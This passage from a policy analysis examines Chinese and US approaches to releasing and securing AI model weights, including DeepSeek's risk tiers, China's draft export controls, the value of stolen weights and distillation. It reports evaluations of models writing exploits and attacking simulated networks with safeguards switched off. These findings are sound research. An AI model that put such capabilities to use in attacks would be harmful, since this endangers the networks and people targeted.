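| Cyberattacks | 60 | 80 | 82 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 55 | 75 | 50 | L1 |
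| Harmful manipulation | 50 | 70 | 62 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 65 | 35 | L1 |

The new model's score of 82 for cyberattacks puts it in L3 for that area, despite its low scores elsewhere. An overall ranking would make it look like an ordinary improvement on what people can already download, because its average of about 57 is much closer to the best open model's 51 than to the best closed model's 73.

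DeepSeek could still offer this model online, behind filters that block requests for help with an attack, if it passed the separate assessment for that channel. To publish the weights, DeepSeek would have to document that the model is far enough below the red line for cyberattacks. Alternatively, it could try to remove some of the model's hacking ability. If that lowered the score from 82 to 70, the model would drop to L2 in that area, and DeepSeek could seek to publish it under the L2 conditions.

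A model's tier can also change as other models improve. Suppose a year later another developer publishes an open model that scores 85 for cyberattacks, while the best closed model has reached 95. DeepSeek's model, still at 82, would now be L1 in that area. As under the US export rule, the comparison with open models determines the tier, so some of the weights DeepSeek withholds may be worth guarding only until a competitor publishes a better open model.

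Under this approach, if several developers each publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, every release may look like a small step even though the total increase in risk is large. DeepSeek tries to account for this by requiring its evaluators to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. But the red-line analysis begins at L2, and a dangerous model could be classified as L1 because someone else had already published a worse one. That model would undergo only the standard safety assessment.

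### What the policy leaves to judgement

ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits. Its staff must decide which tests represent an area of risk, how to weigh conflicting results and how large a safety margin is enough. They must record the margin for an L3 model, but DeepSeek has not promised to publish the full analysis. Each future model's card will summarise the evaluation and the reasons for release, which may not be enough for outsiders to check the conclusion.

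DeepSeek can test closed US models only in the form their developers sell, so it can't compare its own models with the stronger ones that US companies use internally. A model that counts as L3 may therefore still be well behind the real frontier. This makes the policy more cautious than it would be if DeepSeek could test its rivals' internal models too.

It is also unclear how often DeepSeek will withhold anything. Its flagships are meant to compete with the best open models, so a new one could easily reach L2 in at least one area and need the committee's approval. L3 is a higher threshold, and how soon a DeepSeek model reaches it depends on how quickly Chinese developers catch up with US ones. 刘 also questions whether companies will keep voluntary safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. By 5 December the policy had been public for only two days, so it had not yet been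 tested by such a conflict.

### Promises to protect withheld weights

If DeepSeek does withhold a model, it will need to stop others from taking it. The company commits to protecting its models and their supporting infrastructure against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft of the weights. In 程's account, the commitment is a single sentence with no security standard and no level on a scale such as RAND's, so an outsider cannot tell how capable an attacker DeepSeek aims to stop.

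Z.ai made a similar promise earlier, in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul under its former name, Zhipu AI. Signatories agreed to invest in protecting their unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. That commitment is also voluntary and sets no minimum level of protection. The safety measures that Stan reports for Qwen4-Max cover its training and dangerous abilities, not the security of its weights. Alibaba may well have strong private defences, since it runs a large cloud business, but its customers would have to take them on trust.

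Moving from publication to secrecy could create problems. A company that expects to publish a model has little reason to track every copy, and it may give early copies to chip makers and hosting companies so that the model runs well on launch day. If the company then decides that the model is too dangerous to publish, it has to secure or recover all those copies. Employees who believe in open release might also publish the weights themselves. DeepSeek's mention of unauthorised release covers that possibility.

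Under this policy, DeepSeek would withhold models that match the best closed models on sale in areas such as hacking or biology. Criminals would want these models for the same abilities that led DeepSeek to withhold them. Chinese developers may therefore have fewer secrets than US developers for some time, but still come to hold a few that are dangerous to lose, and have less experience guarding them.

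## How the Chinese government treats advanced models

Chinese developers choose which weights to publish, but their government could stop them. Officials have little reason to worry about theft if they see the country's best models as something to offer the world, but if they see them as national assets, they have a stake in weight security even when a company is content to give its models away. Both views appear in official speeches and rules from 2026.

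### Xi's speech and the July talks

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping set out four views on how AI should develop internationally. The first included a call to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". In the second, he asked for greater awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. He closed by urging better measures against loss of control.

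Graham Webster, writing in Tech Policy Press a month later, thought that observers who took the first line as a decision in favour of open weights had read too much into it. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, before the era of large language models. Chinese leaders have also long paired development with security, and a Chinese regulation on generative AI commits the state to equal emphasis on both. Webster concluded that the government wanted both openness and control and had not yet decided how to balance them. Both halves of the speech were familiar formulas, so they are little evidence of what officials would do with a particular model.

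Reuters reported the same month that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possibly limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Unreleased models matter most for weight security. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) repeats the Reuters account, which describes discussions but no decision. The United States had gone further in June, when the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It later lifted the restrictions (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*).

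### The draft export catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export (prohibited) or may export only with a licence (restricted). On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to it. Of these, 23 concern AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the other 17 concern solar power and biomedicine (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026).

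Some of the proposed AI bans would protect the Chinese state's own data and systems. They would stop companies from exporting large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in Chinese data law, and high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. Another ban would cover technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code.

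The licence requirement would affect more of the models that foreigners actually use. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists three tests from the draft's annex, and a model that meets any one of them would be restricted:

- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- its capability is at the leading level worldwide

According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), the annex defines the leading level as ranking in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A model trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data, would be restricted regardless of its size.

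The first two tests can give different results for the same model because many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of weights used for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with 2.5 trillion weights that uses 60 billion of them for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (6 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.44 × 10^25 operations, roughly a seventh of the computing threshold. It would still be restricted because of its size, so a developer short of chips could cross the second threshold while staying well below the first.

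The ministries named no models. By 荣's count, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion weights. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the world's top ten. Most of these are already public and so fall outside the controls, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed and would need a licence. Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba launched a month after the draft, would also need one if it has the 2.4 trillion weights given in a Korean summary.

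Unlike the US export rule of 2025, the Chinese size test does not depend on how good the best open model is, so a closed model with 2 trillion weights would stay restricted even if anyone could download a better one. But the commerce ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which might end the restriction on such a model, though more slowly than the US rule would.

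### Which transfers would need a licence

A Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson explained in an official question-and-answer session that the technology export controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). Selling a model's answers does not count as such a transfer. The spokesperson's examples cover most of the ways a Chinese company could supply a restricted model abroad.

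| How foreigners get the model | Who holds the weights | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Website, app or programming interface | The Chinese company | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | The user | Outside the controls |
| The company's own cloud servers abroad | The Chinese company | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Installation on a foreign customer's servers | The customer | Licence |
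| New open release | Anyone | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Weights already public | Anyone | Outside the controls |

The draft exempts online access, a significant concession to the companies. In July, officials reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to the best models, but the draft would let Alibaba keep selling access to Qwen4-Max anywhere. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the aim as overseeing transfers of the underlying technology rather than use of a service.

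The treatment of open releases looks odd beside the rest. A company would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one foreign bank, but could get a licence automatically to release the same model to everyone. If the ministry's only aim were to keep foreigners from holding the weights, it would have made the open release harder to license than the single installation.

The rule makes more sense if officials are mainly worried about a foreign company gaining control of Chinese technology that others can't get. They had faced such a case with Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks and blocked the purchase in April 2026. In August, Manus said it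 had ended the deal. The journalist 荣 credits the case with pushing the government towards the new controls, and calls the listed technologies "national core assets", which is not the ministry's phrase.

### A new open release above the threshold

If the ministries adopt the draft unchanged, a Chinese developer that wants to publish the model with 2.5 trillion weights from the earlier example would find it restricted because of its size. The exclusion for public technology wouldn't apply, because the weights would still be secret until the release. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also distinguishes between models already published, which are excluded, and future open releases, which can receive automatic licences.

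The developer would therefore apply for a licence. The spokesperson said that companies in such cases could "basically" export as soon as they had filed. Once the weights were online, they would be public technology and the controls would no longer cover them. The licence application would be the government's one chance to stop the release, and the government proposes to make that step almost automatic.

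The spokesperson did not explain when the ministry could delay or refuse an automatic licence. The procedure is little more than record-keeping if the ministry can do neither, but if it can do both, officials could begin reviewing open releases closely without changing the catalogue.

The training data could also change the outcome. A model trained on core data would fall under the ban, which an automatic licence presumably could not override. A developer that collects trillions of words from many sources may struggle to prove that none of the text belongs to a sensitive class.

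The draft would ban the export of technology for AI-driven malicious code and restrict technology for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. A strong general-purpose model can do both kinds of work even if nobody built it for either. If the ministries treat that ability as the listed technology, they could forbid an open release that would otherwise get an automatic licence. If they mean only specialised tools, the same model could go online after a simple filing. The spokesperson did not say which interpretation applies to general-purpose models.

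The ranking test can make it unclear whether a model with fewer than 2 trillion weights needs a licence. Such a model might rank ninth on one public evaluation and twelfth on another, or fall out of the top ten while its developer is preparing the release. The answer could then depend on which evaluation officials use and on the date.

### Registration since October

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. From 16 October until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they export any technology in the draft, and they must also register exports already under way. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for foreign use or passes under foreign control, and the Ministry of Commerce can add other cases. Companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is covered. The ministry asks them to name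 the recipient, the destination country, the intended use and the expected value. These questions suit a sale better than an open release, because a developer who releases weights openly cannot know who will download them.

Two companies completed the process within a week. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish and license models overseas, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). MiniMax confirmed its registration the next day in a statement to the Hong Kong stock exchange. The registration covers some recent models and some that the company expects to release, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters' request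 for comment, so the evidence for its registration is Yuyuan Tantian's announcement.

Token Runner points out that registration is not a licence, although the account's wording makes it sound like permission. It is unclear why MiniMax registered models it had already released, since the announcement excludes public technology. The company may have wanted to cover separate agreements with foreign customers, or may have been cautious while the rules were unsettled. Either way, the two registrations suggest that companies treat an open release as a reportable export and that the government was willing to process such reports quickly.

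The public consultation closed on 15 November. As of 28 October, the ministry had published neither an amended draft nor a final catalogue. Since the consultation closed, Chinese companies have continued to publish some models and withhold others. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max one day after the deadline and kept its weights secret. The timing is weak evidence that the draft influenced this decision, because Alibaba's practice was already to withhold the weights of its Max models.

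### Whether Beijing is closing the door

The argument that China is moving towards closed models is based on the direction of its policy during 2026. Within a few months, officials blocked the sale of Manus, discussed limits on foreign access to advanced models and proposed the new controls. New State Council rules on outbound investment also took effect on 1 July. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites no official plan to end open releases, but the Chinese analysts it quotes describe the catalogue as a way to keep core technologies from leaving the country. They note that China used to depend on imported technology and now exports its own as well, which gives it more to protect.

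Other observers think the government mainly wants the power to stop open releases later. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so. The details of the draft fit this reading better. A government that wanted to end open releases would be unlikely to offer them automatic licences or allow two well-known developers to register within a week. The draft also leaves alone the online services through which Chinese companies earn money from foreign users.

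Beijing could already have stopped earlier open releases, and Webster infers that officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk. The draft adds a formal procedure, with thresholds that companies can plan around and a required filing before each large release. The filing makes officials less likely to learn about a dangerous model only after it is public.

Webster also considered what might change officials' minds. He thinks the commonly predicted threat, that open models will help dissidents challenge Communist Party rule, is unlikely to do so. People in China go online through several layers of identity checks and surveillance, developers build some political limits into the weights, and running the most capable models can require hardware worth millions of dollars. He finds it more plausible that officials would act if open models made cyberattacks on China easier. A joint US and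 British government assessment had rated recent Chinese models as significantly behind in offensive hacking, which may help explain why officials had not yet acted.

In July, Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, made a prediction similar to that of Shen (2026). He said that as open models approach the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, China may conclude, as the United States had, that such models are too dangerous to release, especially openly. AsiaOne reports that Mythos has already worried Beijing and prompted Chinese companies to seek their own versions. If one of them succeeds, the government will have to decide whether a model that can find and exploit software flaws should still get an automatic licence.

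### Export controls and stolen weights

An export licence requirement can prevent Alibaba from handing Qwen4-Max to a foreign customer, but it does not stop a foreign intelligence service from copying the weights without applying for a licence. Neither the ministry's announcement nor its spokesperson's answers set any standard for how companies should protect models they need a licence to export.

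The controls still give the state a reason to care about theft. That reason lasts only until publication for an open model, but it lasts as long as a large closed model stays restricted, because a thief would obtain what the licence was meant to control. It would be strongest for a model that officials had refused to let a company publish. The value of China's secrets would stay low if licences were routine and automatic, and would rise with each refusal.

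The ministry's spokesperson justified the controls on malicious-code technology partly by the danger that non-state actors, whom both governments fear, might obtain it and threaten China's security and everyone else's. That concern applies to a stolen model as much as to an exported one, since a company's refusal to sell the model would not protect anyone if a criminal group could steal it.

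## What US developers could lose to theft

Anyone can download a strong Chinese model, so whether the United States has more to lose from theft depends on how far the best US models are ahead of the free ones and how long they stay ahead.

### The extra value of a stolen model

The extra value of a stolen model is what it can do beyond the best model the thief could otherwise download or build, so it differs from thief to thief. A criminal group can download Kimi K3 but can't train anything like it. Alibaba also has unpublished models of its own, so it would gain less from the same theft.

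The extra value also falls with time, because free models keep improving. Suppose they improve at a steady pace, and the stolen model is g months ahead of them on the day of the theft. After t months the lead has shrunk to g − t, and after g months it is gone. If the thief needs s months to get the model running, the total value of the lead over the months of use is

(g − s)² / 2

where one unit is a lead of one month's progress, held for one month.

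In a hypothetical example, the best US model on sale is six months ahead of the free models, and its developer has an internal model four months ahead of that. A thief would need one month to set up either model. A Chinese developer then publishes a free model that cuts both leads by two months.

| Stolen model | Lead before the release | Extra value | Lead after the release | Extra value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
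| On public sale | 6 months | 12.5 | 4 months | 4.5 |
| Internal | 10 months | 40.5 | 8 months | 24.5 |

The Chinese release removes nearly two thirds of the public model's extra value but only 40% of the internal model's. The internal model is worth about three times as much to a thief as the public one before the release, and more than five times as much after it. If DeepSeek and others begin to withhold their best models, the free ones will improve more slowly and stolen US weights will keep their value for longer.

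A US developer whose model weights are stolen can lose more than the thief gains. If the thief posts the weights online, free models will match the stolen one, and the developer will lose its lead over all its competitors within a day.

### How far ahead US models are

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures the gap by treating models like students in an exam. It gives many models many tasks, and estimates from the results how able each model is and how hard each task is. The chance that model i solves task j is

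p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ turns the difference into a probability. The probability is 50% when the two are equal and rises towards 100% as ability exceeds difficulty. CAISI can then look for the earlier US model whose ability a Chinese model matches.

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects and put it about eight months behind the leading US models. It scored 800 on CAISI's scale, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

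By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched US models that were only two months old. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI committed to its tests in advance and some of them were not public. CAISI later found a smaller gap when it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, which it judged similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2 from the previous December (CAISI, 2026).

When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, some observers thought the gap with US models had closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages and other visible parts of software. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, wrote that K3 had overturned the usual estimate that Chinese models lag by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's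 Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi disagreed in *On Kimi K3*, estimating that K3 was at least four months behind and most likely six, partly because Moonshot had reported every result at maximum effort, a setting at which K3 typically uses far more tokens than its US rivals do in similar tests.

The gap varied considerably in later scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reported that DeepSeek's August update of V4 Pro was roughly ten points behind the best closed models on the company's general index. 박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached 55 by 26 October, three points below the top US model. US developers released stronger models in November, so the three-point gap is out of date. Late that month, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*,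 wrote that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

The lead therefore rises and falls with each large release, so the value of a theft depends partly on when it happens. It also depends on how fast developers are progressing. thezvi remarks that K3 is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, but that "the months are denser now", meaning that developers make more progress in each. A six-month lead in 2026 could be worth more to a thief than an eight-month lead in 2025.

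### Hacking and biology

An average over many subjects can hide a large gap in one of them. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show this clearly.

| Subject | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |

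A thief would have had a strong reason to steal GPT-5.5 for hacking but almost no reason to steal it for solving mathematics problems.

Kimi K3 had a similar weakness. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested whether models could write exploits, programs that use a software flaw to mount an attack, for 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. K3 scored 32% in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The US models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 for none.

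The same testers gave K3 a 32-step attack to carry out on a simulated company network, which they thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best US models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can break into a small, badly defended network at least occasionally. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards, as a thief would.

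Even a score for hacking can combine two abilities, finding software flaws and exploiting them. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained to look for flaws. Z.ai's figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, show GLM-5.3 scoring 84.5% at finding known flaws and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scoring 83.8%. On the exploit test that K3 had taken, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%. A defender mainly needs to find flaws, but an attacker also has to exploit them, and the US model was still well ahead at that.

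Open-weight models are sometimes closer to the frontier in hacking than in general capability. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind in general but four months behind in hacking. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. UK AISI warned that this result did not predict whether open models would soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps it had measured.

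In September, a US developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If so, a thief who took its weights in April would have been able to build such exploits about five months sooner than someone who waited for a free download. The thief could have done a lot of damage in that time, because software companies needed those months to fix the flaws that such models find.

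DeepSeek's latest models look closer still on some tests. 박 reports that the October version of V4.1 Flash completed 57% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis' cybersecurity index, second among the models ranked. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (November 2026) describes a Vals AI test in which a DeepSeek model came slightly behind Daybreak, a hacking model that OpenAI offers to a restricted group.

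These results deserve some caution. On a leaderboard from Vals AI, V4.1 Flash scored 73.7%, one version of Daybreak 73.0% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 70.4%. The models ranked tenth to twentieth were within two points of one another, so the leaderboard barely separates strong models from very strong ones. A US model may also lose points by refusing a task it could do, and a thief could retrain it to stop refusing.

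There is much less evidence about biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US models in the comparison. That result measures how willing a model is to answer, and a less willing model may know more. The science benchmarks in CAISI's general tests don't show which model would be more dangerous either, because a model can answer difficult biology questions without being able to guide someone through laboratory work. A stolen US model could therefore be far more useful to a would-be bioterrorist than an open-weight Chinese one, or barely more useful at all.

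### Models that outsiders cannot test

CAISI's estimates of the gap compare released models. They leave out the internal models that would be most worth stealing, as well as Chinese developers' unreleased models. But if a US company's internal models are at least as good as the ones it sells, they lead free models by at least the measured gap.

Mythos Preview gives some idea of how much larger it can be. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers explain that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn separate flaws into parts of an attack and assemble them into a complete one. This was a main reason Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and also concluded that the model was a major advance in writing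 exploits.

A company can also train a restricted version of a model for a particular job. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed the general GPT-5.6 Sol at finding new flaws and judging how serious they were. Anyone who stole GPT-5.6-Cyber would also benefit from that extra training.

### What a thief could do with the weights

How much computing power it takes to run a stolen model depends on the purpose. To produce a token, a model performs roughly two operations for each weight it uses. The model in the earlier example of China's export thresholds used 60 billion weights per token, so it would need about 1.2 × 10^11 operations for each token.

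The need for chips restricts a thief who wants to run a business much more than one who wants to break into networks. UK AISI allowed each attack on its simulated network up to 100 million tokens. A thousand such attacks would use 100 billion tokens, or about 1.2 × 10^22 operations. That is less than a thousandth of the 1.44 × 10^25 operations used to train the model, so an intelligence service with a modest cluster could run them. A public chat service with 100 million users who each consumed 10,000 tokens a day would need a trillion tokens every day, ten times the total for the thousand attacks.

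Each month that a thief spends setting up shortens the lead by a month. In the earlier example, a delay of three months instead of one would cut the public model's extra value from 12.5 to 4.5. A rival developer experienced in running very large models would lose less time than a criminal group.

Stolen weights also don't include the methods for building the next model, which Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, calls algorithmic secrets. A thief who wanted to keep up with the developer would need these methods too, or would have to steal the weights of later models. The stolen weights still help somewhat in building a successor, because the thief can modify the model and use it to produce as much training data as the available chips allow.

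US developers can lose these other assets without losing any weights. Toner describes Linwei Ding, who was convicted in January 2026 of taking large amounts of confidential information from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US developers. Lohn adds that AI companies now hold lists of thousands of unpatched software flaws. Such a list might be worth more to a foreign intelligence service than the model that produced it, and the service could use it without any chips.

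### Chip controls and the motive to steal

Lohn argues that Americans should not assume China is as determined as they are to have the most capable AI. US companies do not offer their AI services in China, and China's internet controls also block them. Washington relaxed its chip export controls in late 2025, but in April 2026 the US commerce secretary told the Senate that China had not bought any of the newly permitted chips. Lohn takes this as a sign that Beijing is willing to accept temporary shortages to build up its own industry. If Beijing is turning down US chips, it might also hesitate to base its industry on a stolen US model.

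One counterargument is that export controls, which are meant to preserve the US lead, also give Chinese developers a stronger reason to steal model weights. Training a leading model takes a great many chips at once, and the controls make those chips hard for Chinese developers to get. The tighter the controls, the more a Chinese developer saves by stealing a finished model.

Lohn's own evidence partly supports this argument. Chinese companies have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips despite restrictions from both governments, so not every company does what Beijing prefers. But the chip shortage also limits what they could do with a stolen model. A company that lacked the chips to train a model might have enough to run it for research, though not enough to serve the whole Chinese market. Chip controls probably make theft more attractive for uses that need few chips,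 such as hacking.

### Distillation as a cheaper substitute

A Chinese developer that wants some of a US model's ability can try distillation before theft. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported in early 2026 that Chinese companies were training models on outputs from theirs. Toner recounts that Anthropic, which published the most detail, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. At 1,000 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $240,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

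The evidence that distillation took place, which Toner calls strong, is better than the evidence of how much it helped. Anthropic could see the accounts and their requests, but not what the Chinese companies did with the answers. Claims about particular models are weaker. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

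The House committee concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from US models. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies kept up. In Toner's account, developers use distillation mostly to produce training data, which can speed up or replace some stages of training. They cannot copy a whole model this way, and they still need their own chips, methods and engineers for everything else.

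One test result fits Toner's view better than the committee's. Dualuse's *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* compared GLM-5.1 with Claude Opus 4.6, from which Z.ai had allegedly distilled it. GLM-5.1 did better on ten private hacking scenarios built around real flaws, including one that let an intruder take over accounts at a large American bank. If the allegation is true, Z.ai must have added something of its own, since copying alone would not normally produce a model that hacks better than the original. Ten scenarios are too few to conclude much more.

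The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 is weak at exploits. This is plausible because a developer can distil only the answers it can get. US companies try to block requests for help with attacks, so a distiller would collect plenty of good examples of ordinary programming but few of exploits, while a thief who took the weights would get the model's abilities in both.

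US developers can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts, though Toner warns that stricter filters would also catch legitimate customers. Lohn says that code leaked from Anthropic in early 2026 included a routine for corrupting models trained to copy its product. In April, Lohn doubted whether US laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage covered distillation, and thought that a bill just introduced in the Senate might not be strong enough.

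The US technology companies that oppose restrictions on Chinese models don't have to deny that distillation took place, since a company can object to how Moonshot trained Kimi K3 and still want to run the model on its own servers. The value of stealing US weights depends more on whether the model stays available than on how it was trained. A US ban would stop law-abiding American companies from using Chinese models, but thieves abroad could still download them.

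### Public and unreleased models

Theft of a US model already on public sale would seriously harm the United States in only some respects, because a thief could instead buy access, distil some of the model's abilities or wait for a free model to catch up, which has recently taken about four to eight months. Stealing the weights would still let the thief remove the safeguards and use the model unobserved. This matters most in hacking, where a few months are enough to do harm and the US lead in exploits has at times been much larger than its lead in general scores.

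The premise is much stronger for unreleased models, because outsiders can't buy access to them or distil them, and their lead over free models is probably longer. Restricted models such as Mythos Preview fall in between, since a few outsiders can use them and might pass on the outputs.

China has less to lose partly because its developers release model weights openly, but also because US developers have better models. If Alibaba and DeepSeek began keeping all their weights secret, a US developer would still gain little by stealing them, so the inequality between the two countries would last as long as the US lead did. Criminal groups don't have better models of their own, however, so a secret Chinese model that was unusually good at writing exploits would tempt them as much as an equally capable American one.

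## What sharing weight-security knowledge would give away

The best US weights are a more valuable target than Chinese ones, so Washington has good reason to avoid anything that makes theft easier. An exchange on weight security could do that, depending on what the two sides discussed. A thief would gain little from an American expert's explanation of a standard that anyone can download, but much more from a description of unpatched vulnerabilities in OpenAI's network.

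### Six kinds of knowledge

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a rule that still guides cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. Weight security can follow this rule only in part. Publishing a good encryption method doesn't make it less secure, but a company's defences also depend on its staff, buildings and computers. No company manages all of these perfectly, and an outsider who knows the details can look for the mistakes.

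The table gives a rough assessment of what a rival would gain from six kinds of knowledge.

| Knowledge | Gain in defence | Gain in attack | Already public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and frameworks | Moderate | Very small | Almost all |
| Designs for secure hardware and encryption | Large, if the rival can build them | Small for general designs, larger for a particular chip | Research designs, but few product details |
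| Ways to prove that weights are protected | Moderate | Small, unless inspectors visit | Basic methods |
| Staff vetting and insider controls | Moderate | Small for general rules, large for names and exact criteria | General rules |
| A company's actual configuration | Small | Large | Very little |
| Known weaknesses and intelligence on attackers | Large, if the rival faces the same threat | Large until defenders make repairs | Usually only after repair |

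### Standards that anyone can read

The *SL5 Standard* is free to read and sets out a plan for stopping the most capable states from stealing model weights. The draft's acknowledgments include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency. It describes a network with no outside connections. Inside the network, "weight enclaves" hold the machines that handle the weights directly. An enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, and a physical limit restricts how fast data can leave. Data sent between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a fault in one does not expose it.

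The draft builds on a public US government catalogue of security controls. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points to more public guidance, including RAND's matching of its security levels to existing government standards. The profile also lists Anthropic's rule that more than one person must authorise access to the systems on which it develops its most advanced models. Chinese developers have begun to publish frameworks too. Staff from Z.ai and the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

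A private briefing on these documents would still save a Chinese company some time, because an American engineer could explain which requirements cost the most and which can wait. But this advice is about building defences, and an intelligence service planning to steal a US developer's weights has presumably read the documents already.

### Chip designs and encryption

Encryption protects weights while they are stored on a disk or sent between machines, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected part of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read.

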